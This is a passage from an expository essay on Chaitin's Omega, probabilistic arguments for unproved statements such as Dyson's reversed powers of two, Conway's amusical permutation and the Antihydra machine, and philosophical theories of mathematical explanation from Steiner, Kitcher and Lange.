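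The example also shows that whether a particular block of digits is irreducible depends on the choice of machine. Even if a thousand digits of one Omega seem mysterious, we can choose another machine whose Omega can easily be proved to start with a thousand 1s. Chaitin calls such provable digits "fragile facts" that depend on the programming language.

On some machines, the early digits of Omega have an ordinary explanation. The 64 digits that Calude and colleagues calculated begin with six 0s. Only one of the 128 seven-bit strings is a program that halts, and all the longer programs together add less than another 1/128. Omega is therefore below 1/64, so its first six digits are 0.

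But on every universal machine, each formal system that meets the theorem's conditions can determine only finitely many of Omega's digits. A statement about the fifth digit, by contrast, means little until someone names a machine. Chaitin's conclusion is therefore safest as a claim about the whole sequence that doesn't depend on any particular digit.

### Which programs halt

Whichever machine we choose, each of its programs either halts or doesn't, and this determines every bit of Omega. In *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable*, a review of two of Chaitin's books, Raatikainen (2001) quotes Chaitin as writing that there is no reason why individual bits are 0 or 1. Raatikainen answers that they depend on whether certain machines halt, and "that is the reason". Koskensilta gives the same answer.

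We can state this reason more exactly. Suppose the first three bits of some Omega are 101. Then Omega is greater than 0.101, which we can confirm by running programs until the total contribution of those that have halted passes 0.101. Omega is also less than 0.110, because a program that adds up contributions and stops if the total ever reaches 0.110 will run forever. So a finite calculation and one fact about a program that never stops are enough to fix the first three bits, and the same is true for any number of bits.

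This answers the claim that the bits are "true by accident", since it leaves nothing about them open. It is less satisfying as an explanation, because one can still ask why the second program never stops. For many programs there is a good answer. A program that searches for an even number that is not the sum of two odd numbers will run forever, because every even number from 2 upwards is 1 plus an odd number. For the program that waits for Omega's running total to reach 0.110, the only general answer may be that not enough programs happen to halt. Chaitin's theorem guarantees that any given system has arguments like the one about odd numbers for only finitely many bits. Raatikainen identifies what makes each bit 0 or 1, but Chaitin was asking for a derivation.

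By 2016 Chaitin had come close to granting the distinction. He wrote that each bit is determined "in God's mind", or in the Platonic world of ideas, but that "for us, there is no reason why each bit is what it is." Adding "for us" changes the claim from one about mathematical truth to one about what finite reasoners can derive. Raatikainen and Koskensilta could accept the second claim for nearly all the bits, provided it allows that people may come to accept more axioms.

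Raatikainen also questions whether Omega should be called random. He uses the idea of a trial-and-error procedure, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1965. Such a procedure prints an answer and may replace it any finite number of times. Its last answer is always correct, but it gives no signal that it has finished. A procedure of this kind can find the bits of Omega by adding up the contributions of halting programs. Because the procedure is completely deterministic, Raatikainen considers it a serious weakness of the theory that the result qualifies as random.

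In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin explains that his definition of algorithmic randomness deliberately concerns the result and not the process that generated it, so a deterministic process can have a patternless result. But this also weakens his comparison with coin tosses. Omega's bits have the same statistics as coin tosses and also resist compression, but a coin could have landed the other way, while Omega's bits could not have been different once we have chosen a machine.

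### Leibniz's principle

Chaitin compares the bits of Omega to Leibniz's contingent truths, because nobody can deduce the bits from a more concise axiom and they look like the results of coin tosses. But Leibniz thought that contingent truths have reasons, which God can see even though the chain of reasons is infinite. If the analysis of a bit of Omega runs through infinitely many facts about programs, the bit still has a sufficient reason in Leibniz's sense, and it isn't a counterexample to his principle of sufficient reason.

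Leibniz also claimed that every necessary truth has a finite demonstration. Gödel's theorem had already refuted this in 1931, at least if the demonstrations must all start from one list of axioms that a computer can check. Without the restriction to one list, the claim is trivially true, because each truth can serve as an axiom.

Omega adds a counterexample to a third principle, which Leibniz never stated about mathematics. The principle is that whenever a short definition fixes a large body of mathematical facts, some theory much smaller than that body yields all of them. The primes and the digits of pi satisfy it. Omega's definition fits on one line and fixes all its bits, but any theory that yields N of them must be about N bits long. This counterexample is easy to mistake for a refutation of the principle of sufficient reason, because in most familiar mathematics a short definition does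 come with a short way to derive the facts.

### Quasi-empirical mathematics

Chaitin also draws a practical lesson, that mathematicians should sometimes adopt new axioms because they are useful, just as physicists adopt a new law because it accounts for what they observe, without expecting it to be self-evident. He thinks mathematics differs from physics only in degree, and he calls this view "quasi-empirical", a word that comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

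Chaitin doesn't want to abandon proof. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, he argues that each bit of an irreducible axiom is an independent assumption with an even chance of being wrong. A proof is valuable because it lets us assume a few bits instead of many, although long proofs may themselves contain errors.

Chaitin's examples show that some fields already rely on unproved assumptions. Computer scientists freely assume that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Nearly every proof that a cryptographic system is secure depends on an unproved hypothesis. Some set theorists have adopted the axiom of projective determinacy, which states that in certain infinite games between two players, one of them always has a winning strategy. These assumptions aren't self-evident, but researchers use them to organize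 their fields.

The bits of Omega, though, give little reason to adopt this policy. Mathematicians believe P ≠ NP because it fits what they know and has many consequences, so it compresses their experience, as Chaitin says a good axiom should. An axiom that gives the value of some distant bit of Omega has no such support. Calculation can't support it either, because we can't tell from the running total when a bit has settled. The case for P ≠ NP or projective determinacy doesn't depend on Omega.

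Chaitin also admits that the problem is knowing when a fact is irreducible. This problem is worse than it looks for some conjectures he has in mind. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking a counterexample. Showing that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the conjecture would therefore show that it is true, and nobody would need to add it as an axiom. The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which Chaitin once proposed as an axiom, since it is true if and only if a certain program runs forever.

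### The mathematics people study

Chaitin wrote in the same paper that Omega's irreducibility "infects elementary number theory", because an equation about whole numbers can encode the bits. Raatikainen calls the equation "completely artificial", which seems fair, since Chaitin built it by translating a computer program. The equation shows that facts of this kind exist among statements about whole numbers, but not how many of the statements mathematicians have asked about are like them.

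Chaitin's own analysis suggests that the facts in one natural family are not independent of one another. In his 2001 lecture, he pointed out that K questions about whether programs halt never amount to K independent bits of information, because knowing how many of the programs halt is enough to answer them all. Whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers is the same type of question, so Chaitin had to ask whether an equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions instead.

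Raatikainen's example of a more natural unprovable truth is the theorem that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977. It concerns the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit, with every group of e of them given one of r colours. The theorem states that for any e, r and k, if the limit is high enough, there is always a set of at least k of these numbers whose groups of e all have the same colour, and whose size is at least its smallest number. Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Raatikainen adds that it still can't if we add as axioms all the true statements that particular programs never halt. Those axioms would be enough to determine every bit of Omega, so he considers the theorem more unprovable than any fact about Omega's digits.

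This ranking doesn't measure what Chaitin measures. There are infinitely many axioms about programs that never halt, and no computer can list them. The Paris–Harrington theorem follows from one short extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent, and set theory proves the theorem outright. By Chaitin's standard the theorem has a reason, while a long block of Omega's digits does not. The natural examples of this kind that Raatikainen cites all became known to be true because somebody proved them in a stronger system, so none of them can illustrate a truth without a reason.

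Chaitin's theorem also implies nothing about Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture or other open problems. It limits how many bits of Omega any system can determine, and none of these conjectures is known to be undecidable in ZFC. Chaitin told an audience in 2001 that he saw no cause for pessimism, because the century that produced the incompleteness theorems was also spectacularly successful for mathematics. He wanted a theory that would explain that success, but said he didn't know how to find one.

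## Statements believed only because the odds favour them

Nobody has better grounds for betting that a distant bit of Omega is 0 than that it is 1, but the odds overwhelmingly favour many other unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

An accidental truth is a true statement whose only known support is that its failure would be very improbable. Chaitin used "true by accident" differently, for the bits of Omega, which have no such support. Because the definition refers to what people know, a truth stops being accidental once someone proves it. The physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician John Conway each proposed examples that they expected nobody would ever prove.

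### Powers of two written backwards

Dyson's example comes from a 2005 book in which contributors described things they believed but could not prove. He wanted a statement that was true, unprovable and simple enough for non-mathematicians. *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable* (Calude, 2018) quotes the one he chose, that no power of two written backwards is a power of five. For example, 131072 becomes 270131, which is not a power of five.

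Dyson's argument treats the digits of a large power of two as random. Multiplying a number by ten adds one digit and takes about 3.32 doublings or 1.43 multiplications by five, so on average about 3.32 powers of two and 1.43 powers of five have exactly d digits. There are 9 × 10<sup>d−1</sup> numbers of that length. If reversing a d-digit power of two gave a random one of them, it would be a power of five with probability 1.43/(9 × 10<sup>d−1</sup>). The chance that this happens for any of the d-digit powers of two is about 3.32 times as large, or 5.3/10<sup>d</sup>.

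Powers of two above a billion have at least ten digits. The chance is 5.3 in ten billion for those with exactly ten digits, and each additional digit adds a tenth as much as the one before. The total is about 5.9 in ten billion, which agrees with Dyson's "less than one in a billion".

From 25 onwards, every power of five ends in 25, so a power of two that reverses to one of these must begin with 52. Below a billion, only 2<sup>19</sup> = 524288 does. Its reverse, 882425, is not a power of five, because it is 25 times 35297, and 35297 is not divisible by 5. *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (Lipton, 2014) works out this case. Calude ran a short program through the exponents below 100,000 and mentions no exception. If there is none, the chance of one at a higher exponent is less than one in 10<sup>30,000</sup>.

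For powers of three, the same estimate gives about 8.6 in ten billion, but this case also has a proof. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and reversing the digits doesn't change their sum. No power of two is divisible by 3, so its reverse isn't divisible by 3 either and can't be a power of three. Dyson mentions this exception.

Calude asks whether the statement holds for other primes. The proof also works for 11, because a number is divisible by 11 exactly when the alternating sum of its digits is, and reversing the digits changes at most the sign of that sum. For 23 the statement is false, because the reverse of 32 is 23. So a statement that looks just like Dyson's can be provable or false.

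Sometimes the odds become convincing only after some checking. *86 Conjecture* (Khovanova, 2011) discusses the conjecture that 2<sup>86</sup>, or 77,371,252,455,336,267,181,195,264, is the last power of two with no zero among its digits. The first and last digits of a power of two are never zero. If each of the others is zero with probability 1/10, a power with k digits has no zero with probability (9/10)<sup>k−2</sup>. Summing these probabilities over all exponents from N onwards gives an expected number of roughly 40 × 0.97<sup>N</sup> powers without a zero.

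At N = 87 this formula predicts two or three more such powers, so the odds are against the conjecture if we check no further. But a computer can easily check the exponents up to 800. If it finds no other example, the expected number of later ones is about one billionth.

### The amusical permutation

Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, looked for the simplest true statement that set theory can neither prove nor refute, which he calls "unsettleable". His candidate uses a rule he named the amusical permutation, which turns an even number n into 3n/2 and an odd number n into the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Every number has exactly one predecessor, so we can also run the rule backwards from 8, which gives 11, 15, 10, 13, 17.

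Some numbers lie on closed loops. For example, 2 goes to 3 and back to 2, and 4 goes to 6, 9, 7, 5 and back to 4. Conway claims that the sequence starting at 8 never returns to 8. *On Conway's proof of undecidability in elementary arithmetic* (Hines, 2023) reports that Lothar Collatz wrote down this same problem in a notebook in 1932. Collatz's name is now attached to a different question, whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1.

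The sequence should grow in the long run. Half of all numbers are even, and the rule multiplies even numbers by 3/2 and odd ones by about 3/4. Two typical steps therefore multiply a number by 9/8, an average of about 1.06 per step. Twelve steps multiply it by 3<sup>12</sup>/2<sup>18</sup>, or about 2.03. Twelve notes on a piano make an octave, which doubles the frequency, and the name is a joke about this. Running the rule backwards also makes numbers grow, by a factor of about 1.97 in twelve steps. After 200,000 steps forwards from 8 we should expect a number near 10<sup>5115</sup>, and Conway reports that the sequence had passed 10<sup>5000</sup> by then.

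We can also estimate the chance that such a number ever falls back to 8. Each step multiplies 1/n by 2/3 or 4/3 with equal probability, so on average it leaves 1/n unchanged. The chance that n ever falls by a factor of F is therefore at most 1/F. If it were higher, stopping at the moment n had fallen that far would give 1/n an average above its starting value. Once the sequence has passed 10<sup>5000</sup>, its chance of returning to 8 is less than one in 10<sup>4999</sup>.

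Conway calls a statement "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious, when the odds heavily favour it. He points out that such a statement is far less likely to be false than a published proof is to contain a mistake.

He also reports that the sequence that starts from 82 falls by a factor of more than 75,989 between steps 1981 and 2208, although average growth would raise it by a factor of almost 2<sup>19</sup>. He admits that this "casts some doubt on the probabilistic arguments". But his first chart follows six sequences for 20,000 steps in each direction, and such a fall could have begun at any point in it. By a rough calculation, the random model gives about a one in ten chance of seeing such a fall somewhere in the chart, so this one does little to discredit the model.

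Conway's case that the statement is unsettleable is much weaker than his case that it is true. In 1972 he showed that games similar to this one can imitate any computer program. The 2013 paper gives an explicit game with 24 fractions, in which the player repeatedly multiplies the current number by the first fraction that gives a whole number. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a starting number from which the game never reaches 1, but the axioms can't prove this. The starting number encodes a search for a proof of 0 = 1, and the game reaches 1 only if the search succeeds.

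The claim that the game never reaches 1 thus amounts to a statement that the axioms are consistent. It has as much support as their consistency does, and it isn't an accidental truth. Conway adds that, in general, there is no proof that a never-ending game never stops, so we shouldn't expect one for 8 unless there is some reason for it. But his theorem shows only that some games of this kind lack a proof. Others clearly have one, such as a game that doubles a positive number at every turn and so never returns to its starting point.

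### Antihydra

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. A collaborative project has shown that BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(6) is unknown, partly because nobody knows whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, reports that researchers therefore don't expect to find BB(6) soon.

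BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces the machine to a short rule that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, the counter goes up by 2 if the number is even and down by 1 if it is odd, and then the number increases by half of itself, rounded down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the counter after each of them stands at 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. Antihydra stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which happens once there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

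Suppose that odd and even numbers come up like fair coin tosses. Let p be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its present value. Half the time it falls immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 1 three times, so p = 1/2 + p³/2. Since the counter tends to rise, the relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The chance of ever reaching −1 from a value of n is p<sup>n+1</sup>.

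Antihydra starts with its counter at 0 and a 62% chance of halting, so the odds initially favour halting. Only simulation has reversed them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) puts the chance of halting below 10<sup>−200,000,000</sup>, which corresponds to a counter of about a billion. The wiki reports that the counter exceeded 2<sup>37</sup> after 2<sup>38</sup> simulated rounds, and the chance is now about 10<sup>−28,723,042,565</sup>.

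No one has proved that the odd and even numbers behave like coin tosses, so the tiny probability depends on an unproved assumption. The evidence for it is good, because after k rounds the counter is close to the k/2 that the coin-toss model predicts. The wiki relates the question to an old open problem about how the fractional parts are distributed when the powers of 3/2 are multiplied by a fixed number.

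Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, confirm that the question is still open. They count 1,094 six-state machines that nobody has settled. Researchers recognize 18 of them as "Cryptids", machines with a simple mathematical description whose halting depends on a hard open problem. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that any of them lies near the limit of what ZFC can prove.

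### Why good odds don't make a truth unprovable

Dyson argued that if the digits of powers of two are random, his statement is true but unprovable. He wrote that "there is no deep mathematical reason why it has to be true" and that any proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits.

Calude's questions show how far Dyson's argument is from a proof. He asks whether the digits of powers of two are random in the technical sense, which probability Dyson is using, whether the statement is true and whether ZFC can settle it. The digits of large powers of two are not random in that sense, because they are extremely compressible. A program that prints 2<sup>n</sup> needs little more than the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down, while 2<sup>n</sup> has n + 1 binary digits. The digits also follow many patterns. The last decimal digit, for instance, cycles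 through 2, 4, 8, 6. Dyson needs an assumption weaker than randomness, that none of these patterns bears on his statement.

Powers of three show why this assumption is hard to check. Someone who hadn't noticed the rule about digit sums would calculate odds of 8.6 in ten billion and conclude, by Dyson's reasoning, that the statement had no proof.

The odds can also favour a statement that must have a proof if it is true. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) reports that probabilistic arguments classify all but one of the six-state Cryptids as probviously halting or probviously running forever. If a machine halts, a record of its run proves it, although the record may be far too long to write down.

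Mathematicians have also turned predictions from random models into theorems. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Conway describes the method, in which the number of ways to form such a sum is written as P + E, where P is essentially what a random model predicts and E is an error. If E is always smaller in size than P, at least one way exists. Mathematicians have since extended the result to every odd number from 9 onwards. For Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns sums of two primes, nobody has been able to prove that the error is small enough.

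Conway knew this example and thought it wouldn't help with the amusical permutation. Even a proof that almost all large numbers tend to grow would not settle what happens to 8, because 8 could be an exception. This is a good reason to expect that method to fail, but it doesn't rule out others.

The Riemann hypothesis is a more recent case. Mathematicians believed it partly because it implies, in effect, that the primes deviate from their average density about as much as a random model predicts. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) gave it at least a 90% chance of being true. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof in November 2026, found with the help of an AI model. It is about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and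 the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it. The proof is too long for anyone to read, so the hypothesis now has a reason in the sense of a proof, but not yet an explanation that people can follow.

As with Goldbach's conjecture, showing that ZFC can't refute Dyson's statement would show that it is true. Conway makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem. An argument that ZFC can neither prove nor refute an accidental truth of this type would therefore supply the reason it was supposed to lack, though the argument might need an axiom beyond ZFC. Conway accepts this consequence and suggests that the unsettleability of his claim about 8 is itself unprovable, and so on without end.

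Dyson and Conway may be right about their examples, but their only evidence that these statements cannot be proved is that nobody has found a proof, along with a feeling that there is nothing to base one on.

### Reasons for the opposite

Gowers questions what it means for a mathematical statement to be "probably true", since every such statement is either true or false. He proposes that the probability instead concerns the existence of reasons. When mathematicians call a statement very likely, they mean that its failure would be a miracle, that a miracle would need an explanation, and that there is very probably no such explanation.

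Gowers's main example is the belief that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that the digits are all 0 or 1 from some point on. He argues that if pi contained only finitely many 7s, for instance, there would have to be a reason. Experience suggests that signs of such a reason would usually appear early, and there are none in the 62.8 trillion digits computed by the time he wrote.

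This argument depends on the no-coincidence principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. Gowers adds a broader no-miracle principle for events that have no natural probability. If P equalled NP, for instance, there would have to be an easy way to recover two primes from their product, because multiplying them is easy. This would be astonishing and would need an explanation, though no one would call it a coincidence.

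Gowers explains the claim that a reason "probably" doesn't exist by treating the miracle as a member of a class and judging how often miracles in that class have explanations. Such a judgement can be reasonable and still be wrong. The number e<sup>π√163</sup> is 262537412640768743.99999999999925, which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. Someone who knew nothing about it would bet heavily against its being so close. The reason is that a standard formula expands the number as 640320³ + 744 plus extremely small terms. The counting argument for x³ + y³ = z³ went wrong in the same way, because it ignored a structure that rules out all the solutions it predicted.

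An estimate like Dyson's is convincing only together with the judgement that nothing hidden favours the opposite. For Goldbach's conjecture, much evidence supports this judgement. Computers have verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but Gowers considers this fairly weak evidence, because some patterns in number theory first fail at enormous numbers. Stronger evidence is that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes is almost exactly what the random model predicts. The model predicts, for example, that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. A hidden reason for a counterexample would have to leave all these counts unchanged, yet make n − p composite for every prime p smaller than some huge even number n.

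Nothing similar supports the claim that a true statement always has a reason. Gowers cites Don Zagier for the idea that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof of exactly what one would expect. An expected result may not need an explanation, so it is less likely to have an easy proof. Gowers can therefore agree with Dyson that no deep reason lies behind the statement about reversed powers of two, but he infers only that an easy proof is unlikely, not that no proof exists.

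His two principles themselves rest on experience. He offers no justification for them and says that he finds them mysterious.

### Natural statements and ordinary luck

The principles would be false if they covered every improbable fact. The six digits of pi starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting these digits was one in a million, but nobody looks for a reason. If they had been 000000, people would have been surprised, because that result has a much simpler description. For Gowers, a miracle must be very unlikely by our prior expectations and very simple to describe. He mentions that many mathematicians would think of program-size complexity here, but the patterns in actual mathematical miracles are usually far simpler than they need to be for a short program to produce them.

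A statement's simplicity also affects how strongly the evidence supports it. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, according to which no power of 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> is the sum of two primes but every other even number above 2 is. Every calculation so far also agrees with the rival, because 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> is far larger than any known prime. But it would take no miracle to make the rival false, since it fails if the primes go on behaving as expected.

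In Gowers's view, a statement is natural if it doesn't depend on arbitrary constants such as 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>. The 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis isn't arbitrary, because the function involved has a symmetry that leaves only one vertical line in place, the line through 1/2.

Which guess seems natural also depends on what we know. If n points on a circle are joined in pairs by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at one point inside it, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. Doubling seems the only natural continuation. But a short argument shows that the number of regions is at most n<sup>4</sup>, which doubling would eventually exceed. The natural guess then becomes the one polynomial of degree four or less that fits the data, which correctly gives 31 for six points.

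Dyson's statement does poorly by this standard because it depends on writing numbers in base ten. The amusical permutation also looks arbitrary because of its factors of 3/2 and 3/4. But Hines found that its inverse amounts to dealing an infinite pack of cards into three piles, shuffling the second and third together card by card, and then shuffling the result with the first. This makes the rule more natural, and Gowers would count it as a small reason to think someone may yet understand its long-term behaviour.

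Gowers's account leaves room for truths that hold for no interesting reason. To show that we can sensibly assign probabilities to fixed numbers, he took the five digits of 2<sup>1200</sup> starting at the 201st, which he read as 06441, and added them to a million. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before checking he gave the result, 1,006,441, a 7% chance of being prime. It turned out to be prime, as none of the 168 primes below its square root (about 1,003) divides it.

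That calculation proves that the number is prime, but nothing seems to explain why choosing digits this way should produce a prime. Gowers calls the outcome "quite surprising", but its chance was one in fourteen, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't apply. The principle doesn't apply to the six consecutive 9s among the first thousand digits of pi either. The chance of six 9s in a row there is about one in a thousand, and the chance of any six equal digits in a row is just under one in a hundred. Gowers finds the run of 9s surprising, but not enough to need an explanation.

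He gives no exact point at which a coincidence becomes outrageous, though other researchers have since formulated a computational version of the principle that does. He also does not say what a coincidence is in general, a question the philosophers Marc Lange and Alan Baker have taken up. A one in fourteen chance is well short of any reasonable threshold, and the odds against Dyson's reversed power of five are well beyond it.

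## Philosophical accounts of mathematical explanation

Mathematicians sometimes have a proof of a theorem and still ask why the theorem is true. Loughborough University's (2024) overview of research on the subject cites the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who thought that verifying a theorem need not give a reason for it. It also cites Gila Hanna, who distinguishes proofs that explain why a theorem holds from proofs that only confirm that it does.

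Aristotle distinguished demonstrating a fact from demonstrating the reason for it. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by extending one side and comparing the exterior angle with the interior ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), the ancient commentator Proclus argued that the exterior angle couldn't be the reason, because the angles would have the same sum if nobody had extended the side.

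Philosophers often test their accounts of mathematical explanation on the formula for the sum of the first n positive whole numbers, n(n + 1)/2. One proof uses induction. For n = 1, the sum and the formula both equal 1. If the formula holds for n = k, then the sum of the first k + 1 numbers is k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula for n = k + 1. So the formula holds for every n.

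Another proof starts with the sum written forwards, as 1 + 2 + ... + n, and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, retells the possibly apocryphal story that Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, used such pairs to find in seconds that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050.

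The pairing finds the formula, which somebody has to guess before the induction can check it. In a 1978 paper, the philosopher Mark Steiner considered the idea that a proof explains if it could have led to the discovery of the theorem. According to *Explanations of mathematical explanation*, an online summary, he rejected it because of a counterexample from Leonhard Euler's work. He also refused to define explanatory proofs as the ones we can visualize, which he thought too subjective. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, calls Steiner's paper the founding document of the recent literature.

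### Whether induction explains

Philosophers disagree about whether proofs by mathematical induction are explanatory. Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown have said they are, while Steiner and Hanna have said they usually or generally aren't. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tries to settle the matter without a theory of explanation, assuming only that mathematical explanations can't be circular.

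Suppose that the induction explains the formula. Then the case n = 1 is part of the reason why the formula holds for every n, including n = 5. But we could also start at n = 5, where the sum and the formula both give 15. The upward step is the same as before. For the downward step, if the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2, then removing k leaves k(k − 1)/2, which is the formula for k − 1. This also proves the formula for every n, and now the case n = 5 is part of the reason why it holds for n = 1.

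Lange compares two inductive proofs of the same theorem, one starting from the case of 1 and the other from the case of 5. Because the proofs differ only in where they start, he concludes that if one explains the theorem, so does the other. But then the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular, so neither proof explains the theorem. The same argument applies to nearly every theorem that has an inductive proof.

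Baker denies that the proof from 1 and the proof from 5 are equally explanatory in *Mathematical induction and explanation*. The proofs differ at least in that the one from 5 needs a step down as well as a step up. One might also say that 1 has a special status because every other positive whole number comes from it by repeatedly adding 1. Lange doubts that 1 has this status, but concedes that anyone who believes it does can still regard induction as explanatory.

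Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues deny that a general truth explains its instances. If they are right, induction could explain why the formula holds for all n without the case of 1 explaining the case of 5. Lange had anticipated this objection, and compares the formula to a general law for the electric field of a long wire. He says that whatever explains the law also explains the field of one particular wire. The comparison is doubtful for small sums, because the obvious reason why 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 is the addition itself, which doesn't use the formula.

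The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, by John Dougherty, who argues that the two proofs are one proof presented in two ways, so there is no circle. In *Induction, constructivity, and grounding*, McCarthy also rejects Lange's argument and describes the explanatory role he thinks inductive proofs play.

The contrast with the pairing proof is also less sharp than it looks, because that proof assumes that a sum of n terms has the same value backwards, and proving this for every n requires induction. If inductive proofs never explain, then the pairing proof rests on a fact that we can prove but not explain. This is consistent, since explanations have to stop somewhere, but it means that the pairing proof is satisfying partly because it leaves the induction implicit.

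### Steiner's characterising properties

Steiner calls a property characterising if only one object or structure in a family has it. On his account, a proof is explanatory if it uses a characterising property of something in the theorem and lets us see that the theorem would fail for a different member of the family. We should also be able to see how the theorem changes as we vary the object. Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, note that he left the word "family" undefined.

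His proof that the square root of 2 is irrational shows how this works. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, and squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs. The prime 2 therefore occurs an even number of times in a² and in b², but an odd number of times in 2b², so a² can't equal 2b².

If we replace 2 with 3, the same argument works with the prime 3. If we replace it with 4, the argument fails, because 4b² contains the prime 2 an even number of times, and the square root of 4 is a whole number. We can see from the proof that the result depends on 2 not being a perfect square. Steiner doesn't regard the more familiar proof as explanatory. It assumes that a/b is in lowest terms and then shows that a and b are both even.

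The pairing proof also passes the test. For the first n odd numbers, each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so the sum is half of 2n², or n². For the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, the columns are unequal and the proof fails, so it depends on the numbers being equally spaced. The inductive proof works for squares too, given the right formula, so it doesn't show which feature of the whole numbers gives the formula for their sum.

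The best-known counterexample to Steiner's theory comes from Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu's *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*. It is a proof from analysis that mathematicians have found explanatory but that, they say, the theory can't account for. The proof concerns Ernst Kummer's test for whether an infinite series of positive numbers a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + ... has a finite sum. Given any positive multipliers B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> and so on, the sum is finite if there is a fixed positive number c such that, for every n, B<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub> is larger than B<sub>n+1</sub>a<sub>n+1</sub> by at least c times a<sub>n+1</sub>.

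A short argument explains the puzzling fact that any multipliers will do. The quantity B<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub> starts at B<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub>, never falls below zero, and drops with each new term by at least c times that term. The terms after the first therefore add up to at most B<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub>/c. The argument uses nothing else about the multipliers, so any that meet these conditions will work.

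Steiner's definition has trouble with a case like Kummer's test because the theorem already covers every positive series and every choice of multipliers, so there is no particular object to replace with another. A defender could look for a wider family in which Kummer's test is one member among several, and this is hard to rule out because Steiner never defined "family". But the more freely a defender can choose the family, the less Steiner's definition excludes.

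### Kitcher's unification

For Kitcher, whether a derivation is an explanation depends on the whole body of knowledge it belongs to. The statements that mathematicians accept can be organized into many different systems, each deriving some of the statements from others. The best system derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and Kitcher counts a derivation as an explanation if it belongs to this system. He also requires the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must place real restrictions on the arguments that fit them. Otherwise the best system could use a single empty pattern, such as asserting whatever one likes.

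One such pattern is to sum the first n terms of a sequence by finding a formula that starts at 0 and rises by exactly the nth term at the nth step. The formula n(n + 1)/2 rises by n, so it gives the sum of the whole numbers. The formula n² rises by 2n − 1, so it gives the sum of the odd numbers, and n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6 rises by n², so it gives the sum of the squares.

This pattern covers all three sums, while pairing covers only the first two, so Kitcher's standard seems to favour the pattern, which is induction in a slightly different form. Kitcher had already written in 1975, before he worked out this account, that an inductive proof explains its theorem. He and Steiner reach opposite verdicts on the same proof. Joachim Frans has applied the idea of unification to individual proofs, and his examples include the sum of the first n integers.

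The strongest counterexample to Kitcher's account concerns real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebra of the real numbers. For example, every positive number in them has a square root. Alfred Tarski proved that any statement about their numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order is true in all of these systems or in none. We can therefore prove such a statement for the real numbers, using calculus if we like, and conclude that it holds in every other real closed field. The mathematician Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his 1979 book, because "they might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it."

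Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's model on three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model's results contradicted the judgements of practising mathematicians. This could happen because Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of this kind, so one pattern, running the algorithm, is enough to prove all the true ones. Brumfiel preferred arguments that apply directly to all real closed fields, and these take many patterns. Kitcher's requirement of stringency doesn't obviously prevent this conflict, because an algorithm prescribes every step.

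### Lange's salient features

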